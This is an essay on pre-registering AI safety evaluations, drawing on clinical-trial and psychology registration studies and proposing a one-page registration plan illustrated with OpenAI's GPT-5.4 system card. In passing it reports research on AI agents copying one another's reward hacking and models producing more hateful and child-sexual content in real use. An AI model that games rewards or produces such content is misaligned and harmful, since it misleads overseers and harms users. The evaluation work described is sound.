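*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) compared 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

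In 12 of the 25 later trials, the researchers found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If they had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the trials could have reported a success, which is close to the share before 2000.

However, the comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because other things changed around the same time. Journals adopted stricter reporting rules, the institute became more involved in running the trials, and ordinary heart care improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. Kaplan and Irvin write that they can't call the link causal. Success is also more common in other registered trials. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* counts 83 randomised trials with available results, of which 37 (45%) succeeded, though this includes trials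 that only had to show non-inferiority.

Psychologists have gone further with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

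This gap has several possible causes. Registered reports leave researchers less room to adjust their analysis, but they also stop journals from rejecting disappointing results. Researchers may also choose the format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as when repeating someone else's experiment. Preregistration alone may have less effect. Researchers who matched 193 ordinary preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar unregistered ones found no clear difference in the share of positive results, although the preregistered studies typically had larger samples. For a system card, the closest equivalent of a registered report would be a commitment to publish every planned score, whatever it turns out to be.

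Researchers also depart from registered plans without saying so. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found discrepancies in 58. The trial reports gave 76% of the planned primary outcomes correctly and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new. Goldacre and colleagues accepted any change that the researchers had openly declared.

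The five journals were sent a correction letter about each of the 58 trials. They published 23 of the letters, and two of the journals rejected every letter they received. Registration made the switched outcomes detectable, but someone had to spend between one and seven hours checking each trial, and many of the journals' readers never learned the result.

### Registration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers have discussed pre-registration for years. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed pre-registration and registered reports for research on language processing. Two major conferences, ICCV in 2019 and NeurIPS in 2021, also held workshops on pre-registration. But Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, had not seen the workshops change practice.

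Søgaard and colleagues point out that clinical researchers have an obvious deadline for registering a trial: before the first patient joins. Language researchers have no such deadline because their data usually exist already, so they can run a quick experiment and then register only the hypothesis that worked. AI developers have the same problem because they test many versions of a model during training.

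One solution is to register in two stages, as *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) suggests. Researchers record the question, data and measure of success before training a model. After developing the model, but before the final test, they record its details and any changes to the plan. Six doctoral students tried this procedure. When asked what they would do if the final score disappointed them, three described steps that reused the test data, even though they had just filled in a form designed to prevent this. Reusing test data can inflate the score.

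Another solution is to register before the model exists. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, collected prompts and settings that had produced false findings with one model, then tried them on the next model released. The false finding disappeared in about 73% of cases on each of two tasks. They then registered their own experiment before a new model came out, and six of seven false findings disappeared on the first eligible release. A developer could likewise register its safety comparison before it has a new model to test.

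Safety researchers have begun to register experiments too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 registered experiments on whether AI agents copy one another's cheating. Before each experiment, Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis code, and predicted a range for each result. Language models that didn't know the experimental condition then checked every submission flagged as cheating and a random 10% of the others. Vaid discloses that the plan to pool the experiments was made after they were finished. Outsiders can't yet compare the results with the registered plans, because Vaid will release those only with the published article.

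### OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4

No developer appears to have registered a safety comparison with a margin before releasing a model. OpenAI came closest with GPT-5.4, when Williams, Sheahan and colleagues registered forecasts of how often the model would show 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). To make these forecasts, they had GPT-5.4 write new answers in past conversations with GPT-5.2, a method OpenAI later used for GPT-5.6.

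Their main hypothesis was that these forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. They also expected the forecasts to beat ones based on the difficult prompts in OpenAI's system cards.

Williams and colleagues write that they first registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, but Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, reported the release on 5 March. The discrepancy matters little, because the team measured misbehaviour only from a week after release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes.

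The results did not support the main hypothesis. The forecasts beat the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours but were slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). They did beat the forecasts based on difficult prompts (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues caution that this result is not confirmatory, because they corrected two errors after seeing the outcomes.

In one of these errors, the team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses, when the correct figure was 267.7. The mistake made the assumption of no change look less accurate than it was. The average result favoured OpenAI's method before the corrections and the assumption of no change afterwards. The dated record lets readers see that OpenAI corrected the error even though doing so hurt its own method.

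But registration doesn't prevent selective emphasis. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post about the same work, mentions the registration but not the failure of the main hypothesis. It emphasises the behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where OpenAI's forecasts did much better. Nobody could have identified those behaviours in advance, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on them.

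### A one-page registration for a model release

The draft below applies these lessons to a new model. The numbers are examples that a developer could change, but only before testing.

| Item | Draft entry |
|---|---|
| Timing | Part A before the developer chooses which version to release; Part B, naming that version, before the final tests |
| Models | The new model, its direct predecessor and one fixed older model, run with the same settings in the same week |
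| Main measures | Disallowed content, jailbreaks, prompt injection, unauthorised actions and unjustified refusals |
| Tests | Dated copies of the prompts, grader and grading instructions; at least 900 independent prompts per measure, none used on earlier versions of the new model |
| Margins | 3 points, or 1 point where the predecessor passes at least 99.5% (with 1,350 prompts) |
| Analysis | Paired difference with a 95% interval, allowing for related prompts; the same rule for announcing gains and losses |
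| Review | Up to 100 failures and 200 passes per model and measure, chosen at random and graded blind; if staff check any other loss, they also check gains of similar size |
| Reruns | After any change of more than 5 points in either direction, or if an older model's score has moved by more than 2 points since the last release; staff rerun all the models and publish both results |
| Retiring a test | Only after two successive models pass at least 99.5%, and after one release with both the old and new tests |
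| Other results | Published and labelled exploratory |
| Changes to the plan | Logged with the date, the reason and whether staff had seen any scores |
| Record | Held by an outside registry, which opens it on release day, or after a year if the developer cancels the release |

If the two models disagree on 6% of prompts, an unchanged model tested on 900 prompts per measure would have about an 80% chance of passing all five 3-point margins. The blind review would cover at most 3,000 responses in total from the new model and its predecessor. At two minutes each, reading all 3,000 would take 100 hours.

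### GPT-5.4 under the draft

If OpenAI had registered a 3-point margin for each category of disallowed content, it couldn't have called GPT-5.4 "on par" with GPT-5.2 on violence, where the score fell by 7.8 points, or on hate, where it fell by 3.6. Both losses are larger than the margin, so an interval around either one would extend past it however many prompts OpenAI used. Scores in three other categories fell by 2.0 to 2.8 points, and OpenAI would probably have needed thousands of prompts in each to show that the loss was within the margin.

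OpenAI might have chosen a wider margin for violence, since the prompts are deliberately difficult. But readers would then have known how large a loss it was willing to accept. If the test had about 65 prompts, even a 10-point margin would have been too narrow, because the interval would have included a loss of 19 points.

The draft would have affected other statements in the card too:

| OpenAI's statement in March | What the draft would have required |
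|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 made significant gains on two tests of disallowed content | The same information about the six losses |
| A half-point loss on erotic images has "low statistical significance" | The same information about the four small gains in the table |
| The model "outperforms previous models" on simulated mental-health conversations | An interval above zero for each of the three gains, or a weaker claim |
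| Monitorability for agentic misalignment "improved substantially" | A check of this gain as well as the losses |

Data from real use suggest that the loss on hate deserved attention. Williams and colleagues found that between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, hateful content rose from 17.8 to 39.0 per 100,000 responses, and sexual content involving minors rose from 7.2 to 12.3. OpenAI did not have these figures in March. These increases agree with GPT-5.2's original March scores, not with the revised April scores, which turned GPT-5.4's losses in both categories into gains. Changes in how people used ChatGPT could explain part of the increases.

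A developer can follow a registered plan and still learn little if the test doesn't represent real use. For example, registration would not have revealed the rise in extremist content from 0.8 per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4. Both models scored 1.000 on OpenAI's extremism test, so GPT-5.4 could have met a registered margin while getting worse in real use. The size of the increase is uncertain because the GPT-5.2 figure probably comes from fewer than five responses. But for disallowed content in general, across three releases, the difficult prompts correctly predicted the direction of large changes only 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the simulated conversations.

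### Sealed plans, exploratory results and logged changes

A developer can prove that it wrote a plan before testing without revealing the plan in advance. A program turns the plan into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if a single character is altered. The developer publishes the hash before testing and the plan afterwards, so anyone can check that they match. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recorded hashes of its designs and analysis code before any outcomes existed.

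A hash proves only that a particular plan existed. A developer could seal ten plans with different margins and later open the one that best suited its results. An outside registry can prevent this by listing every sealed plan and eventually opening them all. A record on the developer's own computers is weaker evidence, because the developer's staff control the files and the dates.

Pre-registered plans sometimes turn out to be wrong. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) adopted a rule of leaving a flawed criterion on record instead of editing it. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) is stricter and requires a new registration for any change that could affect the model's answers or the scoring. The researchers still waived one of their stopping rules, and disclosed that they had.

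Other safety studies departed further from their plans. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information, has a table comparing each planned analysis with what the researchers did. The table shows that they never ran a planned check of one automated grader against physicians. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) registered equivalence margins but later changed its main statistical method and skipped the registered tests in a second phase. These disclosures may lower a reader's confidence in the results, which would otherwise have been too high.

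Researchers can also publish unplanned findings, as long as they label them as exploratory. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) describes its first study of AI agents this way because the researchers formed its hypotheses after seeing other results. They registered the later studies. A developer that notices a pattern in one release could likewise report it as exploratory and register a test of it for the next.

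### Objections from developers

Developers could reuse most of the plan for each model and mainly update the model names and test versions, which would save time on tight release schedules. Ten reviewers could finish the 100 hours of reading in two working days. If a developer had to release an urgent safety fix before the tests were complete, it could log the exception and publish the results later.

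Some of the most useful tests are built only after training, including several that OpenAI built for GPT-6 Astra. Staff can still register such a test after building it and before running it on the models they want to compare. Vaccaro's template also includes a question about how many prompts researchers tried beforehand. Under the draft, OpenAI's much-revised message-board test would have needed fresh prompts or an exploratory label. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist, goes further and calls for a public plan before the test is built.

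Publishing a plan in full could leak the test prompts. Developers might then train on them, even by accident, and attackers could learn from them. A sealed record avoids this before release. After release, the developer could publish the margins and analysis, keep the prompts private, and let an outside evaluator confirm that the prompts match the record's hash.

A plan can specify how staff will look for failures that nobody has imagined. Williams and colleagues registered a search for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and found none. They had calculated that the search would detect any new kind that occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, provided that their audit caught every kind that appeared at least ten times.

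Compliance in name only is harder to prevent. A developer could register a 20-point margin, or write a plan so vague that any result would satisfy it. Søgaard and colleagues suggest that registration could become a badge of honour that makes findings seem more trustworthy. A weak plan could then mislead readers more than no plan. The COMPare results suggest that developers would often depart from their plans unless someone checked. An auditor could probably compare a card with a one-page plan in a few hours, but would also need the power to make the developer publish a correction, a power Goldacre and colleagues lacked.

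### Capability thresholds as partial commitments

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already make some decisions before testing. Their safety frameworks describe levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, and the safeguards a model at each level would need. Like a registered margin, these thresholds commit the developer to treating certain results as bad news.

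But developers often define these thresholds in words instead of scores, so they have to decide after testing whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic had to make that decision about Claude Mythos 5.1's score on harmful manipulation. A registered plan could have specified in advance what a saturated result would mean.

Capability thresholds also rarely cover losses in alignment. They mostly concern what a model can do, so a model that became less honest or took more unauthorised actions would seldom cross one. Because a threshold is fixed, a model family could get worse with every release without reaching it. Google's child-safety launch requirements are closer to what is needed because they apply to behaviour, but Google reports only that its models met them.

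A developer could add alignment margins to its framework. If a release failed one, the framework could require a named executive to approve it and publish the reasons. California's SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so such a margin might become legally binding. Being binding would make the margin more credible, but it could discourage developers from adding one.
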